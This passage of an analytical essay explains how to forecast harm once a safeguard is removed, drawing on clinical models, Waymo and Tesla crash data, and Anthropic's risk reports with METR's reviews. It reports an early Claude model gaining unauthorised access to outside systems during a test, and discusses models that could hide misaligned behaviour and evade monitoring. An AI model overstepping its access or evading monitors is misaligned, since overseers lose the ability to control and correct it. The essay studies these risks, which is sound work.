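Sometimes a company wants to forecast the risk without a safeguard and check that forecast before removing the safeguard, or after removing only part of it. Ordinary validation, which compares the forecast with recorded outcomes, is misleading here because the safeguard prevented some of the harm.

Suppose a forecaster puts the agent's risk on sensitive tasks at 5% without a reviewer, when the true figure is 10%. The recorded risk is 1.9%, so ordinary validation would make the forecast look more than twice as high as it should be, and the forecaster would lower the forecast instead of raising it.

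*Counterfactual evaluation* compares the forecast with an estimate of what would have happened without the safeguard. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, use doubly robust estimation for this. For the agent, the steps are:

1. Estimate the chance e(x) that the reviewer steps in on each type of task.
2. Use the unreviewed tasks to estimate m(x), the risk of each type without review. This is a working estimate, separate from the forecast under test.
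3. Give every task the value m(x). If nobody reviewed it, add the actual outcome minus m(x), divided by the chance of escaping review.
4. Average these values over all tasks for which the forecaster gave a similar risk, and compare the average with the forecast.

In symbols, the average is

(1/n) · Σᵢ [m(xᵢ) + (1 − Aᵢ) · (Yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) / (1 − e(xᵢ))]

where Aᵢ marks a reviewed task and Yᵢ a harmful one, as before. The added term is inverse probability weighting applied to the errors of m(x). The agent's 10,000 tasks show how it makes up for a mistake in one of the working estimates. The analyst might put the risk of sensitive tasks at 4% instead of 10%, or their chance of escaping review at 20% instead of 10%:

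| | Harms predicted by m(x) | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both estimates right | 109 | 0 | 109 |
| Risk wrong | 49 | +60 | 109 |
| Chance of escaping review wrong | 109 | 0 | 109 |
| Both wrong | 49 | +30 | 79 |

In the second row, the analyst expects four harms in the 100 unreviewed sensitive tasks and finds ten. Counting each of the six extra harms ten times adds back the missing 60. The method offers no protection if the reviewer acts on something that the log does not record, because both estimates can then be wrong.

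Coston and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 simulated cases, in which treatment reduced the rate of bad outcomes from 40% to 17%. They compared an ordinary risk model with one designed to predict untreated risk. The ordinary model scored better against the recorded outcomes but was worse at predicting untreated risk. The doubly robust scores came closest to the true scores.

They then compared the models on calls to the Allegheny County child welfare hotline. The ordinary model again looked better when scored against recorded outcomes. The two models looked about equal on the calls that nobody had investigated, and the doubly robust method favored the model of untreated risk. They could not observe the right answer this time, so they looked at cases in which social workers later placed a child outside the home. If call workers had investigated the half of calls that each model rated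 riskiest, the ordinary model would have missed nearly half of these cases and the model of untreated risk would have missed 27%. This result supports the model of untreated risk without depending on the doubly robust calculation, though it assumes that social workers judged risk well.

### Safeguards that act over time

Keogh and van Geloven (2023) show that when treatment can start at any point, scoring the forecast only on people who were never treated (the "subset approach") is biased, because people who stay untreated differ from those who start treatment. Their method instead follows each person only until that person departs from the treatment plan in the forecast, and applies inverse probability weighting to those who remain.

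In the earlier example of agent runs that turn erratic, the risk among runs that escape review is 1.5%, so a perfect forecast of 4.8% would look three times too high on those runs. Counting each erratic run ten times and each calm run 1.11 times brings the observed risk back to 4.8%.

In Keogh and van Geloven's simulations, the subset approach made a correct model's risk estimates look inaccurate, while their own method scored the model properly. In one set of the tests where they deliberately broke their method's assumptions, it still had less bias than the subset approach in 58 of 64 comparisons.

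They then applied it to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver transplant. The average predicted three-year risk of death or removal from the list because of worsening health was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one, and both were close to the weighted outcomes. But the model was much better at ranking patients by their risk without a transplant (0.749, where 0.5 is guessing) than by their risk with one (0.561). Similarly, a company could predict well which tasks are dangerous without a reviewer but predict poorly which tasks will go wrong despite the reviewer, so it should check each forecast separately.

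### When the forecast changes the outcome

People usually forecast harm so that somebody can prevent it. If the agent's company keeps full review because of the 0.63% forecast, the risk stays at 0.27%. The forecast then looks too high by a factor of more than two, even though it was right about the plan that the company abandoned. This is the *prediction paradox*, in which a useful warning can look wrong because people acted on it. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) point out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* that the more effectively doctors act on a clinical model, the faster its performance will appear to decline.

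A company can protect itself by registering a forecast for each policy it might adopt, such as 0.27% with full review, 0.63% with half and 1.09% with none. It then scores the forecast for the policy it adopted.

Updating the forecast with the new data makes the problem worse. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) give the example of flu in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. A high forecast leads to widespread vaccination, so few people fall ill, and a model trained on the new data could suggest that vaccination is no longer necessary.

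They prove that repeated updating of this kind can settle down or swing back and forth for ever, depending on how strongly people react to the forecast. Suppose that each quarter the agent's company reviews 20% of sensitive tasks for every percentage point of risk recorded in the previous quarter, up to 100%:

| Quarter | Sensitive tasks reviewed | Recorded risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 100% | 1% |
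| 3 | 20% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 20% | 8.2% |

The company keeps mistaking the reviewer's success for safety. If it reacts half as strongly, the swings slowly shrink away and it ends up reviewing about 53% of sensitive tasks, with a risk of 5.3%. The forecast then correctly predicts the result of acting on it, but that doesn't make 53% a good choice, because the figure comes from the updating rule and nobody has weighed the cost of review against the harm.

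Updating can also make an improved model look like a failure. In one of the researchers' simulations, a crude first model had an average error of 0.124. A better kind of model would have had an error of 0.056 if nobody had acted on the first model's predictions, but because people had, its error was 0.197. A manager who saw only 0.124 and 0.197 would keep the worse model.

Some forecasts bring about the result they predict. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes an imagined patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, to whom a model gives a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO (heart and lung support) only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient goes without it and dies. When the hospital retrains the model on such deaths, it gives similar patients even lower chances of survival. *When accurate prediction models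 yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) argues that a model can stay accurate after people start using it and still do harm, and that a drop in its ability to rank patients may be a sign that it is helping.

An AI company could make the same mistake in its monitoring. If it forecasts that chemistry questions are dangerous and has investigators read mostly those conversations, it will find most of its confirmed harms there, whether or not the forecast was right.

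### Stopping rules and comparison groups

Making a change in stages limits the damage from a bad forecast, but only if the company has decided in advance what would make it stop. After an incident, people who want the change to go ahead can usually find a reason not to count it.

The earlier plan first cuts review of sensitive tasks to 70%, with 37 harms expected in the next 1,000 tasks. Suppose the company commits to restoring full review if the count reaches 50. If the forecast is right, the chance of a false alarm is about 2%. If the true rate is 60 harms per 1,000, the rule has about a 92% chance of catching it. The company can restore full review as soon as the 50th harm occurs, which doesn't add false alarms because the count can only go up. If the reviewer had stopped preventing any harm at all, the 50th harm would occur after about 500 tasks.

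Over ten batches of 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about one in five. That seems acceptable when a false alarm means only a few more weeks of review. For harms that the company could not undo, the limit should be a single incident or near miss, and somebody must have the authority to act on it at once. OpenAI took some of these precautions when it released Astra internally. It required the model to pass alignment tests first, initially restricted its use, and set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop the model's work.

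A stopping rule can show that something has gone wrong, but to find out what, the company needs a comparison group, such as a random tenth of customers who keep the old level of review. Suppose the company cuts review to 50% for everyone else and expects 55 harms per 1,000 sensitive tasks, but finds 85. If harms in the comparison group have also risen, from 19 per 1,000 to 30, something other than the cut has made the tasks more dangerous for everyone. The company had forecast that the cut would multiply harm by 2.9, and the observed ratio between the two groups is 2.8. With 1,000 sensitive tasks in each group, the 95% interval for that ratio is about 1.9 to 4.3, so a precise estimate would need larger groups.

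Liley and colleagues suggest a similar approach for updating models, in which nobody calculates a risk score for a randomly chosen group of people, so the score cannot influence their treatment. They warn that these people lose any benefit the score would have brought. An AI company faces the same problem when it strengthens a safeguard but leaves some users with the weaker version. When it weakens a safeguard, the comparison group keeps the stronger protection, so the main cost is money.

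Such groups are still uncommon in medicine. *Prediction without intervention* (2026), a review of models that predict which patients will miss appointments, found that clinics rarely test the resulting interventions in experiments. The clinics therefore cannot tell which patients the interventions help.

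## Removing human supervision from self-driving cars

Self-driving car companies have already removed a human safeguard on a large scale. They first test a car on public roads with a person aboard who can take control, and later run similar cars with nobody in that role. US companies must report crashes in both stages, so researchers can compare crash records from before and after the change.

### Crashes and takeovers

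In San Francisco, self-driving cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). This recorded risk leaves out the crashes that the safety driver prevented. But a supervised rate can also overestimate the risk without a safety driver, because companies tend to keep a person aboard when the software is new or the roads are difficult.

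Counting how often the person took control is a poor way to estimate how many crashes they prevented, because people take over for many reasons and few takeovers prevent a crash. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), employees of the robotaxi company Waymo, estimated in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* that more than 99.9% of takeovers prevented no contact with anything. They found 29 takeovers without which the car would have hit something or been hit, which implies at least 29,000 takeovers in all. Treating each takeover as a crash avoided would overstate the danger about a thousandfold.

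The number of takeovers can fall while the risk rises, for example when a supervisor stops paying attention.

### Simulating what the car would have done

Waymo's solution was to examine every takeover and simulate the next few seconds as if the person had not intervened. The method has four steps:

1. Give the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the takeover, and simulate where it would have driven.
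2. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, replace that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would have reacted, and check again.
4. If they still touch, estimate the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

Adding the simulated contacts to the real ones gives an estimate of the *hypothetical* risk, which is what would have happened with no operator. The method estimates the outcome of each takeover individually, so it works even if takeovers don't resemble other driving, and it doesn't require a separate measurement of how good the operators were.

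Waymo applied it to 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel. The roads had speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour, and the company's driverless service there did not run in heavy rain or dust storms. These were the contacts in the supervised miles:

| Severity | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
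| At least a 10% chance of injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Airbag expected or deployed in any vehicle | 2 | 5 |
| More serious injury expected | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 29 |

The cars had 19 actual contacts in these 6.1 million miles, or 3.1 per million. The report lists two of them as simulated because the operator had taken over before the collision, and the simulation suggested that it would have been somewhat worse otherwise. Without an operator, the estimated total is 46 contacts, or 7.5 per million miles.

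The operators seem to have prevented a larger share of the serious events. Simulated contacts make up 53% of the events in which no injury would be expected, but 81% of the rest. In most of the real collisions, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, which an operator can do little about, while about half of the simulated ones involved vehicles crossing or turning at an angle. Someone who studied only the real collisions would have misjudged both the number of collisions and the main type of danger.

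Waymo simulated each takeover with the software the car was running at the time. A newer version would probably have done better, but Schwall and colleagues point out that its results could be misleading, because Waymo had used the same takeovers to improve that version.

### Assumptions about other road users

After an operator takes over, other road users react to the operator's driving, so their recorded movements are a poor guide to what they would have done if the car had kept driving itself. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian who is not going to cross. The operator takes over and resumes the original speed, so the driver behind never brakes. If the car slows down in simulation while the driver behind follows the recorded path, the two collide, though an ordinary driver would have avoided the collision.

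Waymo addresses this with models of human reactions, which it calibrated on records of real collisions and near-collisions. It uses separate models for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists. The models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis.

In one case, a driver was coming the wrong way down the road at night. Waymo's researchers judged that this driver was significantly impaired or fatigued, so they assumed the driver would not react. In the simulation, the Waymo car stops and the other vehicle hits it at 29 miles per hour. A more alert driver might have swerved, which would have lowered the collision count by one.

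For simplicity, the models simulate a single response to each situation, although real people vary. This could greatly affect the results for the thousands of takeovers that ended without a simulated contact. If each of 29,000 takeovers had a 0.1% chance of a collision because the other driver was distracted, that would add 29 contacts and double the simulated total. Unusually quick drivers might also have avoided some of the simulated collisions, but that could remove at most 29. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the simplification can cause errors in both directions and suggest assigning probabilities to outcomes instead.

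The report also covers far too few miles to show anything about severe crashes. Human drivers in Phoenix have about 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles, according to the benchmark Waymo now uses. At that rate, they would have a 54% chance of driving 6.1 million miles without one.

### Waymo's record without a driver

The 2020 report had too little driverless data to test its forecast well. By September 2020, Waymo had driven 65,000 miles in Phoenix with no operator and had one collision, in which another car rear-ended a Waymo vehicle. The simulation implied about 0.5 contacts over that distance. One collision is compatible with any rate from 0.4 to 86 per million miles.

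Waymo removed its operators gradually. In early 2020, only 5% to 10% of its 1,000 to 2,000 weekly rides around Phoenix were driverless. Waymo (2023) later counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police in its first million miles without a driver.

The latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Waymo compares them with police records of human drivers in the same places:

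| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The first row represents about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. If anything, the reporting rules make Waymo look worse, because driverless operators must report any contact that allegedly causes property damage or injury, while many human crashes never reach the police. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for unreported crashes, but does not adjust the other two figures.

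Some researchers are still unconvinced, including Henry Liu, who is quoted in the blog post *More On Robotaxis* (2026). He objects that Waymo controls what it releases and has driven mostly on slower streets. The benchmark partly addresses the objection about slower streets because it excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. An independent study helps address the objection about Waymo's control over what it releases. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million Waymo miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

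Deaths remain too rare to show whether Waymo vehicles are safer than human drivers. At 127 million miles, they had been involved in two fatal crashes, though not directly responsible for either. That is slightly worse than the US average of about one death per 80 million miles, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have two or more over that distance 47% of the time. The safety researcher Phil Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take around two billion miles.

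All these comparisons are with human drivers, so they do not measure the effect of removing the operators. The Phoenix figures could easily mislead someone into thinking that the supervised rate was a good forecast and that the operators had made no difference. In 2019, Waymo's supervised cars there had two real airbag crashes in 6.1 million miles, or 0.33 per million, and its driverless cars there have since had 0.30 per million.

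In the simulation, the 2019 rate without operators was 1.15 per million, close to the current human benchmark of 1.32 for Phoenix. The later cars had a much lower rate, but they had years of further development and drove on a different mix of roads. The match between 0.33 and 0.30 may be a coincidence that came from removing a safeguard and improving the driving system at about the same time.

### Tesla's supervised cars

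Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the car's owner watches the road. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting an application for regulatory approval in Europe, reports that owners drove nearly two billion miles with FSD in 2025. The rate of major collisions was 40% to 69% lower, depending on the type of road, than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. Major collisions are roughly those severe enough to set off an airbag.

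These figures come from a very large fleet, and comparing Teslas with Teslas removes some differences between vehicles. But owners decide when to use the feature. If they tend to drive themselves in heavy rain, the feature will look safer than it is. Tesla acknowledges that it cannot adjust for traffic, weather or time of day across the fleet, and that the results are not causal estimates.

More importantly for a forecast, the figures describe FSD with a driver ready to take over, which Tesla lists among the reasons for the low collision rates. The figures come with no estimate of how many collisions the same trips would have had without that driver. A takeover simulation like Waymo's would address this directly. Tesla could not use Waymo's result, because Tesla relies on its customers to supervise, whereas Waymo used professional operators with good driving records and checked them for drowsiness.

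Tesla also compares FSD with a US average, but part of that average is an estimate. Government data do not separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does, so the company splits the national rate between the two using the pattern in its own manually driven cars.

### Tesla's robotaxis with and without monitors

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, using a modified version of FSD. At first, an employee who could stop the car sat in the front passenger seat. By January 2026, the service had reported 14 crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) cites the news site Electrek's estimate of one crash per 57,000 miles, based on roughly 800,000 paid miles.

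Electrek called this nearly four times the rate for human drivers, but the comparison is shaky because the reports include very minor events. In the latest batch, one car was standing still when it and a bus collided, and another reversed into a pole or tree at 1 mile per hour, which few human drivers would report. Another estimate in *More On Robotaxis* ranges from 3.6 to nine times the human rate, depending on whether the human figure allows for unreported crashes.

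Tesla began to remove the monitors on January 22, 2026. The fullest count since then comes from Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, an analyst's newsletter that uses NHTSA's files. It lists 19 crashes in total with monitors aboard and 24 without. Mileage for the monitored cars is available only for the first 14 crashes:

| | With monitors, to January 2026 | Without monitors, to September 2026 |
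|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 14 | 24 |
| Miles | About 800,000, paid trips only | Nearly 2 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 17.5 | About 12 |
| 95% interval | 10–29 | 8–18 |

On these figures, the crash rate fell by about a third after the monitors left, but this isn't evidence that the monitors were causing crashes. The whole difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.35 to 1.3. The first mileage figure also leaves out any unpaid driving, which would make the monitored rate too high.

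Much else changed at the same time. Earlier in 2026, there seemed to be between four and eight cars without monitors, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*. By October, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) put the 2026 robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 vehicles, including a new model, the Cybercab, and the service had reached Dallas. Because the cars, places and probably the software were different, the before-and-after difference can't show whether the monitors helped or hurt.

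If the reported mileage figures are right, Tesla's driverless mileage has recently grown faster than its driverless crashes. Motorhead describes a surge in these crashes, from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Tesla told investors over the summer that it had driven 380,000 miles without supervision, and the total was nearly two million by the end of September. Tesla also told investors that there had been "zero notable incidents" in the first 380,000 miles, but it had reported several driverless crashes by then, so the claim depends on what the company considers notable.

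After Tesla removed the monitors, remote employees still drove the robotaxis at times. Motorhead found five crashes that happened while a remote employee was driving, three of them after January 22. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Tesla had therefore replaced one form of human supervision with another, which can also cause crashes. A forecast for "driverless" cars would have to specify whether remote driving remains available and who counts as the driver when it goes wrong.

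The Cybercab's crash record shows how supervision can look harmful. The model had eight crashes in the two months after its service began (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four happened during driverless operation at about 5 miles per hour or less. The two that led to reported injuries happened with a test driver aboard, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Those two happened during high-speed tests, so the likely explanation is confounding by indication, meaning that Tesla put a driver in the car for the more dangerous work.

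### What the public files leave out

NHTSA's crash reports are more useful than company statements, but calculating crash rates also requires mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which uses the reports from every company that files them, can therefore compare only the types of crash. For Tesla's robotaxis, the available mileage figures come from Tesla.

Redactions make it harder to find out what happened in a crash. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes NHTSA filings on three deaths in which one of Tesla's supervised systems was reportedly on, and questions how much the public can learn from redacted records. A system that was on did not necessarily cause the crash, and without a full account, outsiders cannot tell whether the driver tried to take over.

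Some robotaxi crash reports are now readable. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from Dallas in September 2026. The car drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. The file classes this as a minor injury with hospitalization, which on its own would give readers quite a different impression of what happened.

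### Applying the method to AI agents

A company that wants to stop requiring human approval for an AI agent's actions could copy Waymo's approach. Each time a reviewer steps in, the company would save the state of the task, let the same version of the agent continue from that point in a sealed copy of the system, and count the harms.

For the invented agent, this means replaying the 1,800 tasks on which the reviewer steps in. About 91 of them would cause harm without the intervention, which brings the total to 109, as before. The other 95% of the interventions would have prevented no harm, but the reviewer cannot know in advance which ones are needed. Because the company replays these tasks themselves, it does not need the exchangeability and positivity assumptions that reweighting requires.

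However, the replay is likely to be less accurate for an agent than for a car. Waymo had to predict only a few seconds of braking and steering, which physics and human reaction times constrain. The harm from an agent's payment may come weeks later, after a supplier has complained or a bank has frozen an account. A fraudster whose first request succeeds will probably send another. The company would have to model all these people, and errors would accumulate over a much longer period.

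Waymo could also reasonably assume that its software would drive the same way with no one in the driver's seat. But an AI agent may react to what it is told about its safeguards, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, so the replay should use the instructions the agent will have once its safeguards change.

The biggest difference is that car crashes are easier to count than the harms AI agents cause. A crash happens at a known time and place, the car's sensors record it, and the people in the other vehicle have good reason to complain. Waymo's driverless cars have had about 80 airbag crashes, enough to estimate a rate fairly well. If an agent leaks a confidential file or inserts a subtle flaw into a program, nobody may notice, and the company may record the task as a success. A simulated replay has the same weakness, because somebody still has to recognise the harm.

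Even for cars, crash counts miss some dangerous behavior. Grzelewski reports that federal regulators were investigating Waymo cars for illegally passing stopped school buses, and the NHTSA file on Tesla's robotaxis concerns alleged speeding in school zones and lists no crashes. Regulators can treat these as warnings because they know from long experience how such driving injures children. Nobody has comparable experience of which small failures come before many of the worst things an AI agent might do.

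## Judging a developer's published risk claim

AI companies have no equivalent of a crash count for the worst harms their systems might cause, so they publish an argued judgement instead, often one as short as "the risk is low." A reader who wants to know whether that judgement would survive a safeguard change can ask five questions:

- Which safeguards were on when the company collected its evidence?
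- How much of the low risk do those safeguards explain?
- Which cases might the safeguards, or gaps in detection, have hidden?
- Does the claim cover the change the reader has in mind?
- What would make the company assess the risk again?

These questions are easy to answer for the invented agent if its company announces a risk of 0.27%. The reviewer was on and prevented about three-quarters of the harm. The log does not show what would have happened if the rejected payments had gone through. The claim doesn't cover an agent without a reviewer, and the company should reassess the risk if the reviewer's coverage falls. Claims about catastrophic risk are harder to check because they contain few numbers.

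### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic's risk reports make a good test case because they form a series, and outsiders have reviewed several of them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose. They asked whether Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

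The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) widened the assessment to four threats and to all the company's models. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) dealt with a single new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) returned to the whole company. Its ratings for misaligned behavior, which the earlier reports called sabotage, were:

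| Report | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | Low |

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than its Mythos models.

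### What the ratings depend on

Similar ratings can depend on quite different things. In February, Anthropic gave these ratings and reasons for its four threats:

| Threat | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model | Very low but not negligible | No sign of dangerous goals, limited ability to deceive, monitoring and security |
| Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously | Very low | The model is far from able to do it |
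| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Filters, vetting and security for the stronger models; weaker ability in the others |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | The model is not yet capable enough |

Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 had high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge, so its rating for known weapons depended heavily on the filters. If the company had switched them off, that rating would have immediately stopped being valid, while the rating for automated research would hardly have changed. The table is therefore a poor guide to which danger would grow most without safeguards. New kinds of weapons had the worst of the four ratings, but the filters did little to lower it.

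The August report sets out the argument about misalignment more formally. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on it, explains that Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in special ones. It then breaks each part into three factors:

risk = Σᵢ pᵢ · hᵢ · uᵢ

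Here pᵢ is the probability that misalignment of type i exists, hᵢ is the harm to expect if it does, and uᵢ is the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. Anthropic supports the low total with three kinds of claim:

- *Limited capability.* The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they could probably not plan or carry out serious harm without leaving signs of it.
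- *Behavior.* The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm. Severe misalignment that it has missed is very unlikely if it would appear in many situations. If it would appear only in special ones, the expected harm is low.
- *Monitoring and security.* These are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or situation-specific misalignment. For unknown misalignment that affects many situations, Anthropic says only "somewhat likely."

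Mowshowitz points out that the formula is true by definition, and doubts that anyone can measure the factors. It still shows how they depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that severe misalignment has a 5% chance of existing and would do 100 units of harm, of which monitoring and security would prevent 80%. The risk is then 0.05 × 100 × 0.2, or 1 unit, compared with 5 units without monitoring and security.

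Suppose instead that the model becomes good at hiding what it does. It is then more likely to have passed its alignment tests while misaligned, so p might really be 20%. It can also evade monitoring, so u might rise to 80%. The risk is then 16 units, even though the safeguards have not changed. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert capabilities were false.

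### Safeguards that the company thought were on

The list of safeguards in a risk report is itself a claim. In February, Anthropic listed real-time filters among its protections against known chemical and biological weapons, but those filters were not running on its contractor platforms at the time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the later report, describes how Anthropic revised its February rating for this threat from "very low" to "low" after disclosing the eleven-month gap.

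No reader could have found this error by studying the February argument, which was reasonable if the filters were running everywhere. The company's own staff hadn't noticed it either. A reader can reasonably ask whether and how a developer checked that each safeguard ran throughout the period, on every route to the model.

Readers will find it harder to tell how much of the low risk is due to the safeguards. Results from before and after mitigation would help, but a one-word rating combines them. The closest thing to a forecast of risk under different safeguards is a pair of examples in the February report. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. It would consider the harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did such work with very little human oversight, as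 senior technical staff do, though this would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring.

Capability and oversight both differ between these examples, so a reader cannot tell how much each contributes. Anthropic was already using Opus 4.6 in some settings without human operators, so the conditions in the reassuring example did not fully match the company's own use of the model.

### Incidents that nobody had found

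A risk report may cite the absence of known incidents as evidence, but that evidence is only as good as the search for incidents. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real company's system during a test, one of four cases in which Claude gained such access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company identified the January case only in August. Anthropic therefore did not know about it in February, when it rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible".

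The incident might not have changed the rating, because the model was in a hacking exercise, believed or had reason to believe that it was in a simulation, and did not set out to undermine Anthropic. But a developer that missed this case could also have missed others more relevant to sabotage. Anthropic's later, much wider search is better evidence than the absence of reported incidents in February.

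### What the claim covers

A risk report can easily be out of date when it appears. Anthropic completed the main draft of the pilot report on August 20, 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and published it ten weeks later. The August 2026 report came out on August 14 and covered the situation up to July 15. During August, Anthropic changed its alignment and security practices in response to the incidents. These changes were probably improvements, but the published rating describes the earlier safeguards.

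A claim can also cover less than its wording suggests. Three days after publishing the April update, Anthropic edited passages about future risk to clarify that they concerned failures like those already found in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. A reader of the original wording might have thought the company knew how to handle problems it had not yet seen.

The ratings also leave out some threats. The August ratings cover misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but Mowshowitz notes that hacking is not among the main threats. None of the ratings show what would happen if Anthropic removed its cyber safeguards. They also don't cover the risk to a company that gives Claude access to its payment system, because the reports concern catastrophes rather than ordinary losses.

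### Why the rating rose to "low"

When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, it cited "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations." The Next Web reports that Anthropic said its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and that it chose the higher rating to allow for uncertainty.

This response is sensible, because repeated events that an argument did not lead anyone to expect are a reason to trust it less, even if no one has found the faulty step. But it also means that the company's judgement of its own reliability, rather than the eight numbered claims, determined the final rating. Readers have no way to recalculate that judgement, and they cannot tell what further incident would have moved the rating to "medium."

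Mowshowitz thinks "very low" would have been misleading and is inclined towards "medium". He adds that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a total cannot be lower than one of its parts. Anthropic uses that rating to justify confining its analysis to misalignment that arises naturally, which partly answers him, but anyone worried about both kinds still needs a total for both. As far as Mowshowitz can tell, the ratings have no strict definitions, so two people could agree on every fact and still choose different ratings.

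### METR agrees with the ratings but not the arguments

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behavior, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot. Its reviews show that an outsider can often accept a company's conclusion without accepting the company's reasons for it.

METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but disagreed on whether the tests could rule out "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which might not be obvious to an observer. METR thought such reasoning was unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities.

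The disagreement was sharper over automated research. By early 2026, the best models scored too high on existing tests for those tests to measure the limits of their abilities. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the February rating came to depend mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 had said the model could not do their work, the 95% confidence interval would still include the possibility that about a fifth of similar staff would disagree. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no."

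METR (2026) concluded that it would probably have rejected the "very low" rating if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the rating because of its own later tests, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating a key field of research. The rating was probably right, but a reader in February had little reason to be confident of that.

The most important review for forecasting is METR's October 20, 2026 assessment of the August rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident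 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called the work relatively lightweight. It did not inspect the company's systems, so its agreement is an informed judgement about the argument, not an independent measurement. Its criticism does not depend on such access, because the report's argument can be inadequate even if the company has better evidence elsewhere.

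### How long a low rating lasts

A headline reporting that METR agreed with Anthropic would leave out the part of the review that matters most for a forecast. Suppose two companies each face an attempt at serious harm by one of their models:

| Chance that the attempt succeeds | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1% | 1% |
| If the model becomes three times as capable | 3% | 1% |
| If monitoring stops | 1% | 100% |

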